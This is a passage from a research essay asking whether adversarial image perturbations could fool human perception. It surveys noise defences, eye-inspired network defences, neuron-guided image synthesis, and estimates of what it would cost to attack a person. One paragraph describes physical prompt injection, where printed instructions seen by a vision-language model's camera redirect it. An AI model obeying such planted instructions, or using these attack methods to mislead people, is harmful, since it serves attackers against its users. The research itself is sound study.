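| Robustified network, over 10% name the target | about 9 | 3.9 |
| Robustified network, about 60% name the target | 30 | 13 |

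Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 1.3 would obscure a photograph too much for anyone to name its contents 99% of the time. A classifier can resist much larger perturbations than the formula guarantees, but only if it has some other source of robustness. Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers on 49% of ImageNet test pictures against perturbations with a norm of 0.5, and on 12% at a norm of 3.0.

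The theorem applies to human vision only by analogy. Its proof holds for any classifier, so the differences between a brain and a network don't matter, but it requires noise that is independent for every pixel value, follows a bell curve, and has the same σ everywhere. Photon noise depends on brightness, and eye movements shift the whole picture instead of adding something to each pixel. The guarantee also applies to a majority vote over many noisy copies of a picture. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each picture to establish it, whereas a person usually looks once and gives one answer.

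If we ignore these differences, photon noise gives negligible protection. When ten cones each absorb 1,000 photons from one pixel, the light they register fluctuates by about 1%, which at mid-grey corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.002. With p = 99%, R is about 0.005, equivalent to changing a single colour value in the entire photograph by little more than one brightness step. Other noise in the visual system may be much larger, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger to guarantee any protection against the perturbations in the table.

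### The cost of surviving variation

Athalye and colleagues found that attackers usually have to change an image or object more to make it fool a classifier under a wider range of viewing conditions. The average change per pixel was about 100 times larger for their simulated 3D objects than for their flat pictures. The extra viewpoints may not account for the whole difference, because flat pictures and solid objects differ in other ways too. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) also notes that physical attacks are often more conspicuous than digital ones because they have to work under changing light, pose and distance.

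Perturbations that have to work from many angles also tend to consist of broad shapes and large areas of colour, which survive better than fine patterns. A pattern of single pixels raises the target's score only if each pixel lands in the right place. When the picture shifts, shrinks or turns, each pixel becomes as likely to lower the score as to raise it, and the effects average out. Broad shapes and large areas of colour also make a real toaster recognisable from different angles, so a perturbation with a toaster as its target will tend to look something like one.

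Two crafted images that Elsayed showed in his talk seem to have come to resemble the objects that networks mistook them for. One was a poster of a cat, altered so that a network would classify it as a desktop computer from any angle. On close inspection, parts of the poster had begun to resemble a computer. The other was a printed patch that made networks label a scene as a toaster whatever else was in view, and it had two openings like a toaster's slots. Elsayed took such examples as a clue that strong attacks might transfer to people. Menn and colleagues also say that perturbations built with expectation over transformation fit human perception better than ordinary ones.

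But an object that fools a network despite changes of angle, lighting and noise doesn't necessarily fool people. Athalye and colleagues required their altered objects to remain clearly identifiable, and the turtle that a network classifies as a rifle still looks like a turtle to people. A network can rely on patterns that are visible from every side but mean nothing to people.

At the far end of this trade-off, attackers write the message out instead of hiding it. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% for printed instructions placed where a model's camera will see them, and changes of light or angle lowered those rates only a little. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested similar attacks on wearable devices and found that distance mattered more than lighting or angle. Large, clear letters stay legible to both models and people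 when viewing conditions change, but a message that anyone can read is not a perturbation in the strict sense.

The analog argument is therefore partly right. Changes of angle, lighting and noise make it hard to attack people with faint patterns that depend on single pixels. But they also push attackers towards larger shapes and outlines, which are more likely to affect people.

### The variation already in the online experiments

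Experiments on people have already included a good deal of ordinary variation. Elsayed describes an early version of the paired-picture study with 100 participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They showed the same kind of bias as participants in the later versions, except when one picture was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "dog". The effect was small and unreliable for that pair, and Elsayed suggests this is because the two animals share too many features.

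The later paired-picture experiments and the nine-animal experiment also ran online, on participants' own screens, so the same pixel values produced slightly different light for each person.

The published results are therefore averages over viewing conditions, much like the average in expectation over transformation. About 60% of answers named the attacker's chosen animal, and that figure already includes any loss from glare, dim screens and awkward seating, so it needs no further reduction for ordinary viewing. The same is true of the few percentage points of bias from ordinary networks. An attacker who knew a person's screen and room might even do slightly better.

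But the range of conditions was probably narrow. People doing a computer task mostly face the screen from roughly arm's length, so these results are poor evidence about a poster across the street or a phone at a steep angle. A direct test would follow the stop-sign experiment and show people the same altered photographs from several distances and in different light. The coarser patterns from robustified networks should lose the least effect, because at twice the distance the finest detail in a two-step perturbation would be well below the contrast that people can see.

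## Is it the eye or the brain that makes people hard to fool?

Perturbations that make an ordinary network misclassify images barely affect people, and there are two broad explanations. One is the analog argument, that the signal reaching a person's nerves is too blurred, noisy and unsteady for the attacker's calculation to work. The other is that the perturbation arrives mostly intact but changes features that people don't use to recognise objects.

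If the eye protects people from being fooled, an ordinary network should become hard to fool once it receives pictures through something like an eye. If the protection comes from what the brain has learned to rely on, a network could become hard to fool while still receiving exact pixel values.

### A simulated visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) tested something close to the first prediction in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They simulated the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They started from the finding that, across 30 networks, the better a network's internal responses predicted the activity of 102 neurons in macaque V1, the more accurate the network stayed under attack (r = 0.85).

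They then replaced the first layers of ResNet-50 with a fixed model of V1. Its filters respond to edges and stripes of many sizes and orientations, with settings taken from measurements of primate neurons. The model also adds random noise to every response. As in real neurons, the variance of a response equals its mean. The mean response to a picture is 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, so the typical fluctuation is √0.324 ≈ 0.57 spikes, which is larger than the mean response. They trained the remaining layers on ordinary photographs.

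The attacks were white-box and averaged ten gradients at each step to cope with the noise. The first column below gives the average accuracy over six such attacks:

| Network | Under attack | Ordinary damage (blur, fog, noise) | Unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| ResNet-50 with simulated V1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |

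The simulated V1 nearly matched adversarial training under attack and lost much less accuracy on unaltered pictures. But these attacks were much weaker than the ones researchers have tried on people. The L∞ budgets were a quarter of a brightness step and one full step, and the L2 budgets were 0.15 and 0.6. The smallest budget Veerabadran and colleagues used on people was two steps, with an L2 norm of up to 3.0. Dapello and colleagues found that the simulated V1 let the network withstand perturbations roughly four times as large as before, but at four brightness steps its accuracy was close to chance. The 30 robustified networks in Bunzel's survey still averaged 46.69% accuracy at that budget. Reviewers for NeurIPS, which published the paper, also had some concerns about how the researchers measured robustness.

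The noise mattered more than any other part of the model. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 percentage points. This is weaker support for the analog argument than it appears, because most of the benefit came from what the later layers had learned while the noise was present, and less from noise disrupting the attack itself. When Dapello and colleagues trained a network with noise and then switched the noise off for the attack, more than half of the gain in robustness remained.

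A network can also become more robust without processing images as people do. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compared two networks that were about equally robust. One had a simulated V1, and the other simply filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its internal signals. The researchers generated "metamers" for each network, which are artificial images that the network treats as equivalent to a real one. People recognised the metamers of the network that filtered out fine detail much more often.

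### Blurred surroundings and repeated glances

Other researchers have imitated the eye more directly. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) reported that perturbations had less effect when the classifier was given only a selected part of the picture, roughly as the eye selects a part when it fixates. The paper suggested that combining several fixations might help further, but still called the robustness of human perception a puzzle.

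Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, built a more detailed imitation. Their method adds noise to a picture, then reduces its sharpness and colour increasingly with distance from the centre of gaze. At test time, the network processes each picture from five fixation points, chosen by a separate model that predicts where a person would look. On attacked and otherwise damaged pictures, this network was 12 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the same design trained on ordinary pictures. On attacked pictures, it was up to 15 points more accurate than the simulated V1. Adversarial training worked better against attacks but worse against severe ordinary damage.

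Shah and Raj also tested a network that averaged its scores over five rotated, shifted or slanted versions of each picture. It was much easier to fool than the network with the simulated eye, so several views alone are not enough. Both the blur and the loss of colour contributed to the improvement. Shah and Raj propose a largely learning-based explanation, in which people constantly see most of the world in poor detail and so learn to ignore the textures and fine patterns that attacks exploit.

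Averaging over views can help if the perturbation has unrelated effects in each one. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) describes a defence that shifts a picture by a few whole pixels in various directions, realigns the network's internal responses and averages them. If the perturbation's effects on N shifted copies are uncorrelated, the typical size of their average is

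1/√N

times the typical size of a single effect. With 25 shifts, that would be a fifth. The eye's drift shifts a picture by similar distances, so the brain could in principle benefit in the same way. But an attacker who knows about the shifts can look for a perturbation whose effects do line up, which is what expectation over transformation does.

*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) models the direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells in the retina as a filter that weakens perturbations, and reports that this filter outperforms other ways of cleaning up a picture before classification. The same concern applies here, because an attacker can include a fixed filter in the gradient calculation.

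### A defence modelled on eye movements

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to base a defence against adversarial examples on eye movements. They argue that people classify a long stream of frames that differ in position, blur and colour as the eyes move, whereas a network learns to label a single sharp, still picture.

Their network therefore receives several versions of each picture at once. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide, one version keeps the full width and the others are shrunk to 16, 8 and 4 pixels, then enlarged back to 32. Each version also has random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour.

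The second part of the defence has less to do with eyes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, many of the network's intermediate layers still represent a dog. They trained a classifier on each layer and combined the results with a voting rule. The rule adjusts the scores so that no single layer or category dominates. It then rates each category by, for example, its third-highest score across the layers instead of its average, so that one badly fooled layer can't determine the result.

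They reported that under attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the network reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, without adversarial training. These results were close to or better than those of the best adversarially trained networks of the time. The perturbations that fooled the network often looked like the target category, and the researchers took this as a further sign that its vision was closer to human vision.

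Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of this robustness disappeared under a better attack. Using the public code, they trained a network that scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under the standard set of attacks. A longer attack reduced this to 54.0%. The voting rule had kept the attacks from using informative gradients, so they built perturbations on a copy of the network that averaged its layers instead, then applied them to the original. Accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging the gradients over random draws of the noise and shifts lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more draws and a different loss function lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.8%. By comparison, the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 under attacks with the same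 limit on perturbation size.

An earlier version of the evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort found that each round of the attack had started from the output of the previous one. A pixel value could therefore have changed by 160 steps after 20 rounds, instead of 8. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort gives a preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the network, which is better than 13.8% but less than half of the original claim.

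Fort's lecture audience, choosing from a short list of categories, agreed with the network that an altered house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. But Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the perturbations looked meaningful. They argue more broadly that robust networks often produce meaningful-looking perturbations, but a network that produces them may still be easy to fool.

Imitating the eye has given networks modest protection, and the largest claim for it did not hold up. None of these systems copies the eye faithfully, so a better imitation might do more. But adversarial training protects networks at least as well without any blur, noise or movement in the input, so this level of protection doesn't require imitating the eye.

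### What people have learned to ignore

Experiments on people also suggest that the brain, more than the eye, makes them hard to fool. In the nine-animal study by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations from a robustified network fooled people, while equally large ones from an ordinary network hardly did, although people viewed both kinds on the same sort of screen. The changes were easy to see, so the eye can't have removed the ordinary network's perturbations. Participants evidently saw them and recognised the animal anyway.

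Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature f is useful if it tends to go with the right label, meaning that, for two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the average of y·f(x) over images x is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image.

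Suppose a coarse outline gives an average score of 1.0, a faint texture gives 0.1, and the attacker can lower either by 0.3. The outline still points to the right answer, at 0.7, but the texture now points to the wrong one, at −0.2. Training only for accuracy encourages a network to use both.

To show that such fragile features are informative, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture so that a network assigned it to another category, then relabelled the picture with that category. The pictures then looked mislabelled to people, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. A new network trained on them still labelled about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The network must have learned from the alterations, because the visible objects no longer matched the labels.
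Patterns that look like meaningless noise to people can therefore contain information about the category.

Shape is the obvious candidate for what people use instead, and relying on it would protect them. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to two brightness steps, an outline where the grey level jumps from 100 to 150 still jumps by at least 46, but a faint fur pattern that alternates between 126 and 130 can disappear.

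Some work on networks supports this account. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* links robustness to coarse structure in the image. It also describes earlier work in which a network became more robust when researchers trained its internal responses to resemble those of mouse V1. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* also finds that guidance from neural recordings improves robustness, but treats the gain as separable from a preference for coarse or fine detail. So reliance on shape may be only part of the answer.

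Later stages of visual processing in the brain probably matter too. *Monkey upload* notes that V1 neurons respond to simple features such as edges and bars, which makes them highly sensitive to slight changes in a picture. Its method trains networks to match several stages of macaque vision instead of V1 alone. If V1 does respond to small perturbations, later stages must be filtering them out.

Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences that might explain why people learn more robust features: people have richer experience, use vision for many tasks, are sensitive to the three-dimensional structure of scenes, and have recurrent connections, which send signals back and forth within the brain. Nobody has separated their effects in people. More data and tasks don't seem to be enough on their own, since large commercial models have had plenty of both and Nie and colleagues could still steer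 them towards false descriptions. But those models learned mostly from stored data, not from moving around and handling objects. Gaziv and colleagues found that longer viewing hardly reduced people's errors, so slow recurrent feedback, at least, gave little protection against their images.

This second explanation is also incomplete. It accounts for why perturbations built on ordinary networks fail to fool people, who mostly ignore the features those perturbations change, but it doesn't show that people have no fragile features of their own. Finding any would take a much better model of human vision than anyone has.

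### Do mistakes in noise imply mistakes nearby?

One mathematical argument suggests that people must have some such weakness. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the fact that classifiers make mistakes when random noise is added to a picture. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of noisy copies of a photograph, where the noise has standard deviation σ per pixel value. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error is

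d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

This is the expression from randomised smoothing with p = 1 − μ. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the noise has a typical size of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5. A 1% error rate in noise thus implies an error more than 20 times closer to the original picture than the noisy pictures are.

The boundaries of real networks aren't flat, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distances quite well. In one example, a network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong answer found an error at 0.024, so a prediction for one kind of mistake can badly overestimate the distance to the nearest mistake of any kind. For an adversarially trained network,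 errors were further away than the formula predicted.

A weaker result holds for classifiers in general, including people, and doesn't need a flat boundary. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of the noisy copies, where μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For example, if viewers misname 1% of the noisy copies of a 224 × 224 photograph at σ = 0.25, then at least half of the copies are within 0.58 of a picture they would misname. That distance is about a fifth of the smallest perturbation tested on people.

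However, this result applies to pictures that already contain heavy noise, and it doesn't show how close the errors lie to the clean photograph. Noise with σ = 0.25 almost always moves such a photograph by a distance very close to 97. A classifier could be right about everything within 97.4 of the clean photograph and wrong about everything beyond. It would misname about 1% of the noisy copies, and most of the others would be less than half a unit from an error. Yet fooling it would require changing the clean photograph by at least 97.4, far more than the budget of 30 in the wormhole experiments.

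Human mistakes also don't fit the theorem well, because it assumes that the classifier gets a fixed set of pictures wrong. An inattentive viewer might press the wrong button on any picture, which would raise the measured error rate without implying that any particular picture fools people. Only pictures that viewers reliably misname should count, and there may be very few of those in mild noise.

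*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) gives another reason not to infer too much from ordinary mistakes. The researchers studied networks on an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the categories. With a very large amount of training data, mistakes on ordinary test pictures clustered near that boundary, where people also find the pictures hard, but adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere. When the researchers allowed only perturbed pictures that could occur in the task, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with random noise had a similar effect, and the errors that remained were mostly near the true boundary. People may likewise make mistakes on nearly ambiguous pictures without there being, for every clear photograph, a small change that would fool them.

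## How could an attacker search for inputs that fool a person?

An attacker who has a network's weights can compute its gradient, get the same output whenever they repeat an input, and reset the network after every trial. An attacker can do none of this with a person, so even if people also have fragile features, those features are much harder to find.

The biggest disadvantage of attacking a person rather than a network is that the attacker has no gradient. The attacker sees only the person's answers, each a single button press. These contain less information than a network's scores, because the scores change slightly even when the label stays the same.

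A person's answers to the same input also vary. Neuron-like noise helped protect the networks with a simulated V1, and *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that it also protects networks that process sounds. An attacker can reduce the randomness by averaging a person's answers, but each extra answer takes more of that person's time.

The attacker also can't undo a trial's effects on the participant, who remembers the last picture, gets tired and adapts. Showing the next picture to someone new avoids the memory of earlier trials, but then the attacker is testing a different brain.

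### The cost of blind search

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether one particular change makes people choose "cat" more often. Without an effect, they choose it 50% of the time. With the effect, they choose it 52% of the time, which is the bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured at their smallest budget. The attacker accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of answers this takes is

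n ≈ (1.96 · √(0.50 · 0.50) + 0.84 · √(0.52 · 0.48))² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the two requirements, and the square roots measure how much single answers vary.

Running this test once for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 photograph would take about 740 million judgements. At two seconds each, one person would need 47 years without a break. The results would also be unreliable, because about 7,500 values would pass the test by chance even if none had any effect.

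The real cost would be far higher. The 52% came from changing values all over the picture together, and a single value does much less. If all the values contributed equally, changing one would move people's answers by 0.02/150,528, or about 0.00000013. The number of answers required grows with the inverse square of the shift, so testing one value would take about

4,900 × 150,528² ≈ 10¹⁴ judgements,

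or more than 12,000 from every person alive.

A sensible attacker would therefore test whole patterns, so that many small effects add up in one trial. The attacker can also search only among pictures that an image generator produces from a short list of numbers, called a code, and can use earlier answers to decide what to try next. The largest saving comes from a surrogate model, because the attacker can do the whole search on the model and use people only to check the results. The table shows the cost at 4,900 judgements per test:

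| What the attacker tests on people | Tests | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel value separately | 150,528 | 740 million |
| Each number in a 4,096-number code | 4,096 | 20 million |
| Ten finished images from a surrogate | 10 | 49,000 |

Stronger effects are also much cheaper to detect. A shift from 50% to 60% takes only about 190 answers.

Gaziv and colleagues used surrogates because they considered a white-box attack on human vision impossible. But a surrogate doesn't help if its weaknesses differ from people's. Researchers can use brain recordings to make a surrogate more like human vision, though most of the detailed work has used monkeys.

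### Images that drive chosen neurons

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a surrogate model to control neurons in the monkey visual system. They built the surrogate by combining the network AlexNet with a fit to the recorded neurons, and used it to compute which image changes should make a chosen neuron fire more. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, summarise two tests of this method. In the first, the synthetic images drove chosen neurons more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic images did. In the second, the goal was to excite one neuron while leaving others recorded at the same time quiet, and the synthetic images came closer to it than hundreds of naturalistic images did.

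In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) searched for images using recordings from real neurons instead of a model of them. They recorded from inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. An image generator turned codes of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and a genetic algorithm searched for codes whose pictures made a neuron fire more.

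Each run began with 40 random textures. The monkey looked at a fixed point while each picture, 3 degrees wide, appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank of 100 to 200 milliseconds. The algorithm kept the ten codes that had produced the most firing and made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly altering the codes of that generation, favouring those that had produced more firing. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours and at most 10,000 presentations.

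The neurons' responses to the synthetic images changed reliably in 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys. Average firing rose by 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. In 24 experiments, the best synthetic image drove the neurons reliably more than the best natural image tested, and the natural image did reliably better in only one. Responses to a fixed set of reference images stayed level or fell slightly, which Ponce and colleagues attribute to adaptation. The search worked even though the monkey's brain did not return to its starting state between trials.

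A search guided by a neuron has an advantage over one guided by button presses, because small improvements in the image change a neuron's firing rate long before they would change an animal's behaviour. Ponce and colleagues let the algorithm change the picture freely, without keeping it close to a photograph, so the images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

Making a neuron fire also doesn't determine what an animal sees. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* points out that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images that have little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

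### Altered faces, shown to monkeys and people

To connect neural activity to perception, Yuan and colleagues fitted a network to the responses of 22 neurons in one monkey's face patches, areas of IT that respond strongly to faces. The responses were recorded while the monkey viewed about 1,000 pictures of objects. The model explained around 40% of the variation in the neurons' responses to pictures not used for fitting.

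In their main attack, Yuan and colleagues altered photographs of human faces until the model predicted the pattern of activity that monkey faces produce. They compared this attack with several other methods, including blending in the most similar monkey face, translating the face with an image generator, and attacking 14 ordinary networks. They also turned monkey faces and patterns of noise into human faces.

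Their largest budget was a mean squared change of 800 per pixel value, or a typical change of √800 ≈ 28 brightness steps. For a 224 × 224 picture, that is an L2 norm of about 43, compared with 30 in the main experiment by Gaziv and colleagues.

Two monkeys looked at a fixed point while each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds. A classifier trained on their neurons' responses told unaltered human and monkey faces apart about 98% of the time. With the largest changes allowed, it classified 19% of the human faces altered using the neuron model as monkey faces. The rate was 21% for faces altered using the image generator, and 16% when the researchers turned the generator's changes upside down. Because the upside-down changes worked about as well, the neural recordings are only modest evidence that the attack's effect depended on the specific changes it made.

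The results with people were stronger. Online participants had at least a second to look at each picture, with no mask afterwards, and chose between "human" and "monkey". With the largest alterations allowed, they answered "monkey" for 64% of the human faces changed using the neuron model. The altered faces evidently contained something monkey-like and didn't just confuse people into guessing. When Yuan and colleagues instead used blur, noise or other untargeted damage of the same size, people answered "monkey" for at most 14% of the pictures.

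The neuron model worked better than blending for turning human faces into monkey faces, the hardest change to make, but blending was the best method for the other two changes. It succeeded on 77% of monkey faces, with some realignment of the target face, and on 94% of the noise patterns. People readily see faces in noise, and blending, though crude, was enough to exploit this.

Images made using a model of only 22 neurons in one monkey could mislead people. How well each image worked on the monkeys' neurons correlated with how well it worked on people, about as closely as differences between individuals allowed. An attacker may therefore not need recordings from the intended victim, at least for features that monkeys and people share.

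When Yuan and colleagues fitted models only to unaltered pictures, the models predicted neurons' responses to altered ones much less well. An attack pushes pictures away from those used to fit the model, so it relies on the model's predictions where they are least reliable. Altered images computed on ordinary networks barely affected people or monkeys, even when the largest changes were allowed. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the mean squared change needed to fool the networks was less than a hundredth of that needed to fool people, though they add that this exaggerates the difference, because effective attacks are much easier to build for networks.

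### How sensitive is one neuron?

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, dealt with this problem by refitting the model to the attacked images. They measured how far a small perturbation can move the response of a recording site in IT, where one electrode may pick up several neurons. If rᵢ(x) is the response of site i to image x, its sensitivity to that image is

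sᵢ(x, ε) = max |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)|, over all δ with an L2 norm of at most ε.

They averaged this over many images, then divided by the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered images. A value of 1 means the worst perturbation changes the response by about as much as the response normally varies from one photograph to another. This scaling allows comparison of neurons, whose responses are measured in spikes per second, with network units, whose scale is arbitrary.

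Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in one monkey over six days. The monkey looked at a fixed point while pictures covering 8 degrees of its view appeared for 100 milliseconds each, with a grey screen shown for 100 milliseconds after each one. After each session of about five hours, the researchers adjusted a robustified network to that day's responses, then used it to compute new perturbations for the next day. They shuffled the pictures so that an image and its altered version were 25 minutes apart on average, so adaptation to the image is unlikely to explain the results.

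Refitting on more responses increased the effect of perturbations with a norm of 1 by a factor of 2.7 between the second day, when about 20,000 responses had been recorded, and the sixth, when about 100,000 had.

For the same size of perturbation, units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times more sensitive than the monkey's IT sites, but units in two networks that had been made more robust were slightly less sensitive than those sites. Guo and colleagues attacked the networks with full knowledge of their weights but attacked the monkey only through an imperfect model, so the neurons' true sensitivity can only be higher than the measured value.

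Small perturbations could also reverse a site's preferences. One site normally responded weakly to dogs, but a perturbation with a norm of 2.5 made it respond to a dog picture as strongly as to its favourite category. On average, sites needed a norm of about 4.0 for this. With a norm of 10, their firing reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their favourite categories. Even then, the altered pictures usually didn't look like those categories.

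People could hardly see the smallest perturbations. In a separate online experiment, 50 participants saw two pictures for 100 milliseconds each and judged whether they were identical. When the perturbation had a norm of 1, they were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The experiment collected about 138,000 judgements across all perturbation sizes, enough for 28 of the tests in the calculation above.

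None of this shows that such small changes make anyone misname an object. Guo and colleagues computed each perturbation to change the response at one site, while recognition depends on many neurons. If the brain averages 1,000 neurons, and a perturbation shifts one response by twice its normal variation and leaves the others unchanged, the average shifts by 0.002 times that variation. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct these errors when it combines many neurons, or in a later area. They also take seriously the possibility that recognition itself is fragile and nobody has attacked it well enough to find out. An attacker could try to shift the responses of many neurons in the same direction at once, which these measurements do not test.

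Perturbations with a norm of about 4 reversed the preferences of single neural sites, whereas Gaziv and colleagues needed a norm of about 9 before even a tenth of people's answers named the target animal. Error correction could explain the gap. But Guo and colleagues used a model fitted to the neurons they attacked, while Gaziv and colleagues used networks that weren't fitted to any person, so a better surrogate might narrow the gap. Testing this would require attacking people's answers and refitting the model over many rounds. Wei and colleagues took a first step with their ambiguous digits, but they refitted their networks to each person only once.

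Guo and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that, above an L2 norm of about 20, an attacker can fool people by simply pasting in part of another object. With a typical distance of 130 between photographs, a budget of 30 is enough to replace about (30/130)² ≈ 5% of a picture with part of an unrelated one, and the budget of 43 that Yuan and colleagues used is enough for about 11%. Both groups compared their images with blends of whole pictures, which may not be the most efficient way to add a frog or a monkey. A comparison with pasted images would be a fairer test of how much the surrogate contributes.

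### From public models to a copy of the brain

Attackers could have very different degrees of access to the person they want to fool. From least to most:

| Access | Gradients | Repeatable answers | Reset | Available today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public vision models | Of the model only | From the model only | Of the model only | Yes, to anyone |
| Large-scale testing on users | No | Only as averages | New users instead | Yes, to large online services |
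| Recordings from one person | Of a model fitted to that person | Only as averages | No | Yes, in laboratories |
| Full brain emulation | Exact or approximate | Yes | Yes | No |

Public models are already enough to find some images that fool people. Gaziv and colleagues used them to make most participants name a different animal, without any recordings from those participants or trial runs on them. Attackers can now also download models that predict the brain's responses. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) describe one, TRIBE v2, in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. It predicts responses to video, sound and text as measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. They trained it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others.

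Without any data from a group of people, TRIBE v2 predicted the group's average brain response better than most members' own scans did. On the clearest recordings, its correlation with the group average was near 0.4, about twice that of the median participant. Its accuracy rose with more training data and showed no sign of levelling off. Since Meta has published the weights, an attacker could use the model to search for videos that it predicts will raise activity in a chosen brain region.

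Such a search might find weaknesses that people don't have. TRIBE v2 receives pictures, sound and text through existing AI models, so a perturbation could fool one of those models and produce a false prediction about the brain. In Yuan and colleagues' study, images designed with the neuron model to look like monkeys also fooled ordinary networks 80% to 100% of the time when the allowed change was smallest, though people mostly still saw a human. Scans are also slow and coarse, since the predicted response to a briefly flashed picture peaks about five seconds later and each measurement combines the activity of many neurons.

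Testing on users is the only one of these methods that measures behaviour directly on a large scale. A service with 100 million users could collect 740 million judgements by asking each user seven or eight questions. It would more likely measure clicks or purchases, which are closer to what an attacker wants than judgements about cats. It could also train a surrogate model on the results. Researchers have done something similar in simple laboratory tasks, steering people's choices with a model trained on other people's behaviour. But averaging over users favours inputs that work on a typical person and hides effects on unusual individuals.

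Recordings from the intended victim can capture some of those individual differences. When d'Ascoli and colleagues adjusted TRIBE v2 with at most an hour of one person's scans, its predictions for that person improved. One of their simulated experiments, modelled on real scanning sessions, showed a picture every eight seconds, which allows only 450 pictures in an hour.

In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used models of eight people's brains to generate images that should strongly activate chosen regions. For each person, they started from the same 1,000 photographs and kept the 50 images with the highest predicted response. In all six visual regions, one person's images resembled each other more than they resembled other people's. For a region that responds to faces, one person's images showed mostly groups of adults, while two other people's showed young children.

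Those individual differences are predictions, but the researchers also tested some images on people in a scanner. Images aimed at the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, changed its activity as predicted in people who had not contributed to the models. An upsetting photograph might do the same, so changing amygdala activity is not the same as controlling what a person feels or believes. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) also describes building images from fMRI models and showing them to people in a scanner, including images built for other people.

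A search can also use a person's brain activity as feedback while they look at images. *MindPilot* (2026) guides an image generator with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals through the scalp. It treats the brain as a black box and uses a substitute model to guide changes to the next image. The researchers tested this on people in a mental-matching task. In a separate task on regulating emotion, they guided the search with people's own ratings instead of EEG.

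These methods could let an attacker tailor images to one person, but that person would have to lie in a scanner or wear electrodes. *StimFlow* (2026) notes that recent models of this kind predict a single response to each image, although real responses vary from one showing to the next. An attacker could therefore use them to estimate which image should work on average, but not how reliably it would work.

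A full brain emulation would be software that reproduces one person's brain closely enough to respond as that person would. Nobody has built one for a human. An attacker who had one could save its state before each picture, restore it afterwards, and fix the random numbers that simulate neural noise, so that the same picture always produced the same response. At normal human speed, 10,000 copies could make 740 million two-second judgements in about 41 hours.

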